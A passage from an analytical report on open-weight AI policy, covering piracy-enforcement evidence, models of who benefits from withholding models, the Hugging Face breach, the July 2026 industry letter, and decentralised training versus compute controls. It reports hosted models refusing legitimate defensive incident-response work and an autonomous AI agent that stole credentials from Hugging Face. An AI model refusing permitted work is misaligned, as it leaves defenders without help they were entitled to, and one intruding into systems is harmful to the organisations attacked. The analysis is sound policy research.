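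His case also shows that prosecutors need a law that will survive in court. In the same period, a Berkeley graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, challenged the encryption rules, and courts accepted that source code was protected speech. NTIA notes that some commenters claim similar protection for model weights, though it also cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who denies any general right to distribute them. If the commenters are right, American prosecutors would struggle to punish publication itself, even if they could easily identify the publisher.

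In April 2009, a Stockholm court convicted four men behind The Pirate Bay of assisting copyright infringement. Some of them went abroad, but the authorities eventually caught them, so these committed distributors did not escape punishment. Yet three years after the verdict, The Pirate Bay was still the most popular piracy site in Britain, with a reported 3.7 million users, according to Danaher and colleagues.

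Elbakyan, who lives in Russia, has neither paid the almost $20 million in damages that American courts awarded against her nor closed Sci-Hub in response. But when publishers sued her in India at the end of 2020, she largely stopped adding new papers while the case continued, apparently because she thought she could win. She left the existing papers online. The chance of official vindication influenced her more than the damages did, which suggests that even committed distributors may respond to a court they consider fair.

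In May 2013, the State Department told Wilson to take down the pistol files because posting them might break export rules. He complied, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times and were sharing them elsewhere. He later sued, and in 2018 the government agreed to let him publish, but a federal judge blocked the settlement at the request of several states. This outcome is particularly bad for a policy of punishment after release, because the files remained almost as available after Wilson complied as before.

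These four cases are a biased sample. They became famous partly because the material survived, while people who backed down early or never published left little to study. Punishment may have deterred many of them. But the files survived in all four cases, which is still a serious problem for the case for punishment if the concern is a single dangerous model.

### Blocking and closing piracy sites

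The best measurements of pressure on intermediaries come from film piracy. British courts ordered the six largest internet providers to block access to The Pirate Bay in 2012, to 19 more video piracy sites in 2013 and to a further 53 in 2014. The orders left the pirated films online, and people could still look for another site or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in a different country.

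Danaher and colleagues used records from people who had agreed to let a research company monitor their browsing, including 24,620 people for the 2014 blocks. Everyone faced the same blocks, but heavy users of the blocked sites had more to lose than people who had never visited them. The researchers therefore tested whether heavier users changed their behaviour more, compared with the months before the blocks.

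| Block | Visits to blocked sites | Use of paid legal streaming | Other piracy and VPN use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Down 80–95% | No lasting increase | More use of other torrent sites and VPNs |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Down 80–90% | Up 8% | Less use of file-storage sites, no fall at other torrent sites, more VPN use |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Down 88% | Up 7–12% | Less use of unblocked piracy sites, no clear change in VPN use |

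The increases in legal streaming are for people who had used the blocked sites. They streamed more legally when many sites were blocked at once, but went elsewhere when only one was blocked. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the trouble of finding and learning to use another site. They reason that if the blocks had frightened people, visits to every kind of piracy site should have dropped in 2013, but visits to the unblocked torrent sites did not. In terms of the decision rule, the blocks made the file harder to get and left the fear of punishment largely unchanged.

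The study follows people for only three months after each block, and they may have found new sites later. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, gives unrestricted funding to the research centre involved, though Danaher and colleagues report that they worked without outside control. *Website Blocking Revisited*, Smith's earlier report on the 2014 blocks, estimated that total piracy among affected users fell by 22 per cent. The 2020 paper makes no claim about how much use of unblocked sites fell, because the heaviest users were already using them less before the blocks began.

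Closing a site that stores the files is a stronger measure. In January 2012 the US government seized the servers of Megaupload, which held 25 million gigabytes of users' files, much of it pirated film. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries, using data from three major studios. Before the closure, the share of internet users who visited Megaupload in a month ranged from under 2 per cent in the United States to almost 17 per cent in Spain. Sales rose more where the site had been more popular. Danaher and Smith estimate that the closure raised digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks.

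By contrast, when German authorities shut Kino.to, which provided links to films stored elsewhere, new sites soon took its place and legal viewing did not increase. Danaher and colleagues think Megaupload's closure worked better because it destroyed the file storage itself, which would have been expensive for other pirates to rebuild.

A model file would be much easier to replace than Megaupload's collection, which was as large as 125,000 full-size copies of the 100-billion-parameter model. Anyone who had kept a copy of the model could upload it again in an afternoon with a good connection. The model would also be easier to find, because someone looking for a notorious model wants one particular file, whereas a film pirate needs a site with a constantly changing selection. The piracy results therefore probably overstate how much a takedown would achieve against a single model that has already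 circulated. They are a better guide to what would happen if every major host removed a large collection of modified models at once.

### Casual and determined users

Legal alternatives also helped the film industry, because people who could no longer find a pirated film could pay for Netflix. Someone who wants an AI model for writing or programming can switch to a legal one, so blocking should work fairly well on casual users. But a person who wants help with a biological weapon has no legal service to switch to, and has more reason to keep searching.

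The evidence on heavy users of piracy sites is partly encouraging. Smith's early analysis of the 2013 blocks, *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, found that the heaviest users increased their clicks on paid streaming sites by 23.6 per cent, against 3.5 per cent for the lightest. In the 2014 data, monthly visits to piracy sites of all kinds fell from about 264 to about 78 among the 122 people who had used the blocked sites most. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since people selected for an unusually busy period tend to do less afterwards, and 78 visits a month is still a lot. Film studios benefit from fewer visits even if some piracy continues, but a person who wants an AI model needs only one successful download.

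Suppose that 10,000 casual users and 10 determined ones want a banned model, and that pressure on hosts stops 90 per cent of the casual users and 10 per cent of the determined ones. The total number of users falls from 10,010 to 1,009, but the number of determined users falls only from ten to nine. The policy therefore removes about nine-tenths of the harm if each user does a similar amount, but only about one-tenth if the determined users do nearly all of it.

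Which case is closer to the truth depends on the harm. Sexual images of real people made without their consent are closer to the first, because many casual users each do some damage. NTIA notes that people already make such images with models well below 10 billion parameters, the size at which its definition of a powerful model begins. Limits on large clusters would do little about models that small, so pressure on hosts and payment companies is probably the better tool. Biological weapons are closer to the second case, and a ban that merely drove a capable model underground would leave most of the danger in place.

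## The case against restriction

Critics of restriction argue that denial often delays defenders more than attackers. A state or a well-funded criminal group that cannot download a model may be able to steal one, distil one, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has fewer options. If attackers find a substitute sooner than defenders do, withholding the model can leave defenders worse equipped than their attackers.

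### Marginal risk

In an older version of the argument, from 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, web search or older software. For example, a model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia adds very little risk.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An assessor identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with the increase, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found gaps in six. Because of the gaps, none of the six could show on its own that open models had made society less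 safe, though this did not make the studies wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it to be low in the search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. For sexual images of real people, they judged the risk to be considerable, because users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. They thought it was generally too late to keep such small models out of circulation, but they supported action against versions built specifically to make such images.

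Kapoor and colleagues' finding on software is now dated. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to automate the search for vulnerabilities. By September 2026 Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, was arguing that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The method is still useful, since the harm from GLM-5.3 depends on what its users could have obtained elsewhere. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits. It also gives no way to calculate how long a restriction would delay each group.

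### Who finds a substitute first

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) calculates how long attackers and defenders would each wait for an adequate substitute if a laboratory withheld a model it already had that was useful for both attack and defence. He assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant annual rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. He chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

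The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt). Releasing the model gives everyone access immediately, but by time t it has made a difference only to a group that would otherwise still be waiting. The expected capability that release adds to a group is therefore

q·exp(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. The table sets q at 1 for everyone. The rate in the last row is an assumption added here for people with almost no alternatives, whose average wait would be 20 years.

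| Group | λ | Added after 6 months | Added after 1 year | Added after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Misusers with few alternatives | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

At one year, release adds 0.39 to the adversaries and 0.50 to the defenders. The adversaries gain less because more of them would have found a substitute anyway.

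Commey also adds up how long each group can expect to have the capability under restriction, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate of ρ, the total is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), which increases with λ, the rate at which the group finds a substitute. Restriction therefore gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. At his discount rate of 0.35, adversaries can expect 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90. The advantage is only about two months, and a defender would still find a substitute before an adversary 42 per cent of the time.

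The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. In his main example, Commey sets this usefulness, q, at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Release then adds more to the adversaries for about the first seven months and more to the defenders after that. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, the argument reverses. With substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries after a year and 0.22 to the defenders.

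Nobody has measured the real rates. They can't be inferred from the reported lag of a few months between open and closed models in cyber capabilities, because a group may need much longer to obtain a model and put it to use. The argument is strongest for a state that already has an equivalent model, since withholding another one does not deprive it of anything. Restriction would then be worthwhile only if it prevented enough misuse by others, and enough of the permanent losses that can follow a release, to outweigh the harm to defenders.

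### People without a substitute

Someone who cannot steal weights, train a model or pay for stolen access has a λ close to zero. Release then adds almost the full value of q, however long the period. The reasoning that makes restriction look futile against states therefore supports restriction against misusers with few resources.

Critics often say that determined people will find a way, but Commey's model suggests that determination matters only if it leads to a substitute. In the model, each group chooses how much effort to put into searching for one, and groups that want the capability more search harder. That effort raises λ, the rate at which a group finds a substitute, only to the extent that it is effective. A lone extremist may be at least as determined as an intelligence agency and still take far longer to find a substitute.

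The one-year figures show how much can depend on such people. Suppose that a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated adversaries' hands, and ignore all other effects. Release then produces a net gain of 0.11, excluding the misusers in the last row, to whom it adds 0.95. Once they are included, release is no longer worthwhile if a unit of capability causes more than about 12 per cent as much harm in their hands as in those of sophisticated adversaries. The actual percentage could well be lower for a tool that only skilled people can use, and could be far higher for one that lets novices do serious damage.

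One laboratory's restraint can keep a capability from people with few resources for years, but only until someone else publishes an equivalent. Commey assumes that groups find substitutes independently, but a public release by another company or a grassroots releaser would give all of them a substitute on the same day.

### Four ways to handle a model

Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer runs the model on its own servers and decides who may use it. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the public does. Under the other two, the developer publishes it immediately, with either safeguards or minimal restrictions. Commey calculates a welfare score for each policy by counting the benefits of access and subtracting the harm from attacks and any lasting losses, such as those caused by being unable to recall a published file.

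He then calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of thirteen assumptions, and repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges for each assumption.

| Policy | Best in the main set | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

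Commey warns that these shares depend strongly on the ranges he chose. Controlled access comes first in only 7.7 per cent of cases with the narrower ranges, but almost ties for first place with the wider ones. He also warns that the shares are not probabilities, so the 43.6 per cent for publishing with safeguards is not the chance that it is the right choice.

Within the main set, the share of cases in which controlled access is best falls from 25.3 per cent in the quarter of the range where sophisticated adversaries find substitutes most slowly to 12.9 per cent in the quarter where they find them fastest. The harm done by casual misusers, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, makes a larger difference here than the speed of sophisticated adversaries, which critics of restriction tend to emphasise. Controlled access is best in 2.5 per cent of cases where casual misuse is lowest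 and 38.2 per cent where it is highest.

A defender-first window works as a compromise only if defenders turn early access into protection before adversaries find a substitute. At Commey's main rates, a selected defender has about a 70 per cent chance of doing this within a year. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast, the chance can drop to 11 per cent, and a longer window barely helps.

Grassroots modifiers create a further problem for the policy that wins most often. Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove a published model's safeguards, but that the safeguards still discourage many casual misusers (62 per cent in his main example). But one modifier can publish a version without the safeguards, and casual misusers then only need to find it.

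The model does not include redistributors, who could plausibly reverse the ranking by sharing an altered file without the safeguards. In the worst case, the safeguards would no longer discourage anyone, and the score for publishing immediately with safeguards would fall from −1.11 to −2.21. The defender-first window, which scores best in the main example at −1.07, ends in the same kind of release and would fall below −1.6. Controlled access would then become the best policy at −1.46. The real effect would probably be smaller, because many casual users might never look for the altered file.

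### Hugging Face's incident response

The best-known recent example of open weights helping defenders comes from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into some of the company's internal systems and collect passwords and other credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Staff first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code.

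The team then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack data and credentials stayed inside the company. The hosted models may have been more capable in general, but they were almost useless for this task. A defender with a paid account at a leading provider can therefore still lack an adequate substitute for an open model.

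Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to supply them to everyone, "not just the biggest companies" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His company's business depends on open models, but that does not make him wrong about the refusals.

One incident cannot show that open models do more good than harm. Nobody repeated the investigation with a hosted model that did not refuse the work, so it is hard to separate GLM-5.2's contribution from its users'. The case also does not show how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, or how many attackers open models help. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, chiefly an unreleased one, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, so the intruder was not using a published model.

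Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack. Commey suggests two ways to give defenders access to capable models without publishing the weights. Providers could offer an emergency mode to incident responders whose identity they have checked, or approved organisations could keep a private copy of a model.

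Both options favour defenders whom somebody thought to approve in advance. A volunteer who maintains obscure but widely used software might not be among them, and could download open weights without applying. But that volunteer might not be able to run the model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for its open-weight model Kimi K3, so most volunteers and small hospitals could not run it. Commey finds that a defender-first window can be better than immediate release if attackers put a published model to use before defenders do, even though immediate release gives both groups the file at the same moment.

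### The July 2026 letter

Kimi K3 also set off a political dispute. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the best American systems at a fraction of their cost, and the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. On 24 July, an open letter from 25 companies and organisations, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

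The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in models they can inspect. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and weaken competition.

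The original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face. By 3 August there were more than 270, among them Amazon, Google, OpenAI and EleutherAI, the research group that began with volunteers. Anthropic did not sign.

Many of the signatories stand to gain from open models. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an opinion piece, notes that downloaded models still need chips, most of which Nvidia makes. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it little and undercuts rivals that charge for theirs. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* adds that the French company Mistral publishes open models and that the venture capital firms on the list fund start-ups that cannot afford the leading closed models.

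Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest. When the letter first appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google later signed the letter, so commercial interest does not fully predict which side a company took.

As Commey points out, a company that profits from restricted access has little reason to consider the protection that defenders lose, and one that profits from wide adoption has little reason to consider the harm that misuse does to strangers. Either could choose a policy that is good for its business and bad for everyone else.

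### Restrictions that miss their target

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank with less obvious commercial interests, made a similar case in August in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). The paper accepts that open models lack the guardrails of closed ones, but argues that guardrails also create risks if they stop people from finding and repairing security holes. Its example is the Hugging Face case, and it quotes a company post that names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused.

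Brookings also opposes a ban on Chinese open models. It compares one to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice at home while Chinese manufacturers came to dominate other markets. By analogy, a ban would mainly burden American users and do little to slow the models' spread abroad. The comparison works better for trade than for security, because wider ownership does not make electric cars more dangerous, as it may for AI models.

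Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with part of this when he answered the letter on 27 July. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and denied that Anthropic had ever sought to ban open weights as a category. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without addressing misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". MacCarthy's case for a ban rested partly on businesses complying with it, but Amodei did not see those businesses as the main danger.

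Amodei disagrees with the letter's signatories, who assume that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely. His main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing protection would take years even in the best case. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He also supports a different kind of denial, keeping powerful chips from China.

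If he is right about biology, a release could do great harm even if every hostile state already had an equivalent model, because it would give nearly the full capability to people who had none. The letter's argument is stronger for software, where a model that finds a flaw can also help fix it, although the fix protects nobody until people install it.

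## Can grassroots groups train a capable model themselves?

Limits on large firms' releases would do little to stop a grassroots group that could train its own substitute for those firms' models. So far, groups training over the ordinary internet have roughly matched a leading open model of 2023, using hardware that would cost one or two million dollars to rent. A larger run now under way depends on a wealthy sponsor and a commercial data centre. Most of these projects' leaders are easy to identify.

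### Why compute is the input to control

Training takes data, methods and compute. Datasets and published methods are as easy to copy as model files, but chips are physical objects, and a chip in use for one training run can't be used for another at the same time. Advanced chips are also expensive, and a few companies, chiefly Nvidia, supply most of them.

Large collections of chips are also easy to spot. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) put the power demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) notes that satellite images and power grid monitoring can reveal sites that large. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty with compute caps.

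Governments could control access to chips in several ways. With customer checks, a cloud company finds out who wants to rent a large amount of computing power and why, and can turn them away. Each company sees only its own machines, so the checks work better if companies share what they know. A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip, and owners would have to report selling or scrapping one.

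Location verification would let the authorities check that a registered chip is where its owner claims. Servers at known locations send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A related proposal would require chips to hold a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it.

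Thresholds require anyone who owns a cluster above a certain size, or trains a model with more than a certain amount of compute, to report it or meet safety duties. The table follows Rahman's May 2026 description of the law, except on customer checks, where it relies on Kryś and colleagues.

| Control | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, training runs | Report runs above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the data are mainly biological sequences | In effect from October 2023 to January 2025 |
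| The same order, clusters | Report clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Lapsed with the order |
| EU AI Act | Safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Law |
| California's SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports from developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million | Law |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Identify customers who rent large amounts of compute | Work on schemes progressing too slowly in July 2025 |
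| Chip registry | Report who owns each chip | Proposal |
| Location verification | Chips confirm roughly where they are | Proposal |

Neither of the two laws in force prevents anyone from training a model. They place duties on developers, which a government can enforce only if it knows who the developers are. US export controls deny advanced chips to some buyers, but they target foreign countries rather than hobbyists. The measures that would deny compute to an untraceable domestic group have mostly not been put into effect.

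The thresholds in those laws are also well above anything a grassroots group has trained. The lapsed American rule on clusters would have applied at about 100,000 of the imaginary chips in the earlier examples. The draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100s is thousands of times lower.

### How decentralised training cuts communication

A model ordinarily learns in small steps. In each step, every chip takes part of a batch of text and calculates how that part would change each of the model's parameters. The chips then combine their results before starting the next step. For a large model, this means exchanging an enormous amount of data hundreds of thousands of times, so data centres connect their chips with very fast cables.

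Home internet connections are far too slow for grassroots groups to train a capable model themselves. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange of data between computers would take about eight days. Training required about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

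Researchers avoid most of this delay by letting the sites work alone for longer. In a method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different text for many steps. It then subtracts its new parameters from the shared starting ones, which gives an update. The sites exchange their updates and calculate

new shared model = old shared model − α × (average update)

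where α sets how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the new model is simply the average of all the sites' copies. Each site downloads the result and starts another round. The inventors of DiLoCo found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

Compression further reduces the data that sites must send. The team that trained Covenant-72B, the largest completed run of this kind with a detailed public record, divided each update into blocks of up to 4,096 numbers. Their software sent only the 64 largest numbers in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This shrank a full block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. Each site saved what it left out and added it to later updates, so small changes were eventually sent too.

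The Covenant team's sites exchanged updates every 30 steps and needed roughly 4,400 times less traffic than if they had swapped full updates after every step. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then communicated for about 70 seconds, so their chips were training about 94.5 per cent of the time.

These savings make training less efficient, because the sites' copies of the model diverge while the sites work alone, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing about a third of the compute. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, a project would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same performance.

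DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models. Alternatively, each participant can hold a few of the model's layers, and the text passes through the layers in sequence. Each participant then needs only one ordinary graphics card, but the machines have to communicate constantly, and if one drops out, the others need a way to continue without it.

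### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported in *Covenant-72B* that they had trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Most of them work for Covenant AI, a company that builds AI on blockchain networks. By the standard approximation, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. Each was expected to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips a generation newer than the H100. Nobody had to approve participants in advance. A program called Gauntlet tested whether their updates improved the model and rejected those that looked copied or faulty. Participants whose updates passed earned tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain network.

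The finished model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Llama 2. It did worse on two tests of common sense (80.6 against 84.3 per cent, and 75.9 against 80.4 per cent). After further training as a chatbot, it solved 26.3 per cent of competition mathematics problems, while Meta's chatbot solved 10.7 per cent.

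Earlier decentralised models had done far worse. On MMLU, where guessing would get about 25 per cent, INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect, scored 32.7 per cent, and an early version of Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience scored 24.2 per cent.

Covenant-72B used a little over half the compute of Llama 2 70B, but this does not mean that decentralised training is more efficient. Its developers had almost three more years of research to draw on, and they attribute the differences in scores mainly to data and training recipes. Llama 2 70B was also an old model by then. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

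None of these tests measures whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A group that wanted a capable open model in 2026 could have downloaded a much better one than Covenant-72B for free, so Covenant-72B matters mainly as evidence of what grassroots groups could do if large firms stopped publishing open models.

### Other runs

Several projects have claimed larger models, but parameter count is a poor measure of a training run, so the table also gives the number of tokens and the compute. The compute figures for Orion-100B, Pluralis-8B and Marin are calculated using the standard approximation.

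| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s at about 14 sites |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 peers per round, with at least eight B200s each |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 A100s in five data centres |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |
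| Marin, due to finish in December 2026 | 535 billion, of which 23 billion work on each token | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | One commercial provider |

Orion-100B had more parameters than Covenant-72B but was trained on about 700 times less text. Cruz presents it in *Orion-100B* as a test of whether the assembly-line method works at that scale. His company, Macrocosmos, stopped training after about two days because of the cost. At the run's average speed, processing as much text as Covenant-72B did would have taken almost four years. All the chips were in American data centres and outsiders could not contribute, so Orion-100B was decentralised only in a technical sense.

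In June 2025, Macrocosmos invited the public to help train a 15-billion-parameter model on an earlier system, which failed almost immediately because of overloading and deliberate attacks. Sabotage is a serious problem for any project that accepts anonymous help. The Covenant team's success with Gauntlet suggests that developers can manage it, at least when each contributor must supply a rack of expensive chips.

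Pluralis-8B is closer to what people usually mean by grassroots training. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system was 63 per cent as efficient as a data centre with H100s, and the model learned almost as well as one trained centrally. But the run used only about one-eighteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B.

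Decentralised training need not lead to open weights, either. In the Pluralis system each contributor holds only one slice of the model, so a contributor who wanted to publish the model on principle would not have all of it. The company is working on ways to prevent anybody from extracting the rest, because it wants to keep the model's value among the people who trained it.

In its own press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims to have developed a decentralised model with 107 billion parameters, larger than Covenant-72B, in July 2025, using technology from a collaboration with China Mobile. The company also said it was retraining the model in public and would publish the weights. 0G Labs is a start-up working with the world's largest mobile operator, which makes it quite different from a loose group of volunteers.

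The largest open project by a small group, Marin, is centralised. It is a research project with ten full-time staff at an organisation called Open Athena. In August 2026 it began training a model that will take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B used. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that the project started in 2024 with chips lent by Google and had one full-time employee until it joined Open Athena a year later. With those chips it trained an 8-billion-parameter model that equalled or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests.

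The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife paid for the new run's computing time on machines at the cloud company CoreWeave. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives 1 December as the expected end of the main training. If the run succeeds, it will show that lack of staff does not hold small groups back. But Marin got its chips because a rich donor and a cloud company chose to help, and either could have refused. The run would also break the draft treaty's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, so denial would work well against a project like this if governments adopted such a rule.

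### Starting from a published model

Grassroots groups can also contribute to someone else's training. Much of the recent improvement in AI reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and further training favours the methods that scored well. Generating the attempts takes a large share of the computing, and separate machines can do it with little communication between them.

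Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines generated attempts to improve QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI calls it the largest decentralised run of its type. However, Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause.

The method may still appeal to groups with little money, but like any other modification of a published model, it depends on another developer releasing the original.

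### The gap to the largest runs

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 44 times as much as Covenant-72B. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones, such as the run for xAI's Grok 4. A thousand times Covenant-72B's compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

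Decentralised training has been growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training, meaning the largest runs by leading companies, has recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year. The time needed to close a gap of size G is therefore

log G / log 4

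which gives 5.0 years for a gap of 1,000. Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. The difference is unimportant given how rough the inputs are.

The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI derives it from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. Spread over five full years, that increase would be about 14-fold a year rather than 20-fold, and at that rate a 1,000-fold gap would take six and a half years to close. The series also began with very small runs, and multiplying a few machines by 20 is easier than multiplying a few thousand.

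The decentralised runs of 2026 fall well short of the forecast trend, although one slow year would not disprove it and a much larger project could still appear. Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs of 2025 at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the largest runs grew 20-fold from the top of that range, they would pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that compute, and Pluralis-8B, which came later, used even less.

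Epoch AI doubts that slow connections will limit decentralised training soon, because it sees plenty of room for technical progress. INTELLECT-1 used only two fairly basic ways to reduce communication. Stronger compression could in theory have allowed a model eight times as large, which would have taken about 64 times as much compute to train because larger models also need more text. Covenant AI has already used similar techniques at scale.

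Obtaining enough chips is a harder problem. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the largest data centre held less than 2 per cent of them. Many chips probably sit idle for long periods, but a decentralised project could persuade only some owners to contribute. Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate how many might:

| Network | What it assembled | Training run it might support |
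|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins | 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak | 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days |
| Bitcoin | About $30 billion of equipment | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |

The Folding@home figure is close to GPT-4's compute, and the Pluralis run gives a similar result. Matching GPT-4's compute in 40 days would take about 270,000 machines like those that trained Pluralis-8B, even if adding machines caused no loss of efficiency. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. But Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's speed directly to AI, which involves a different kind of calculation. An AI project might also attract fewer people than Folding@home, whose volunteers were helping medical research.

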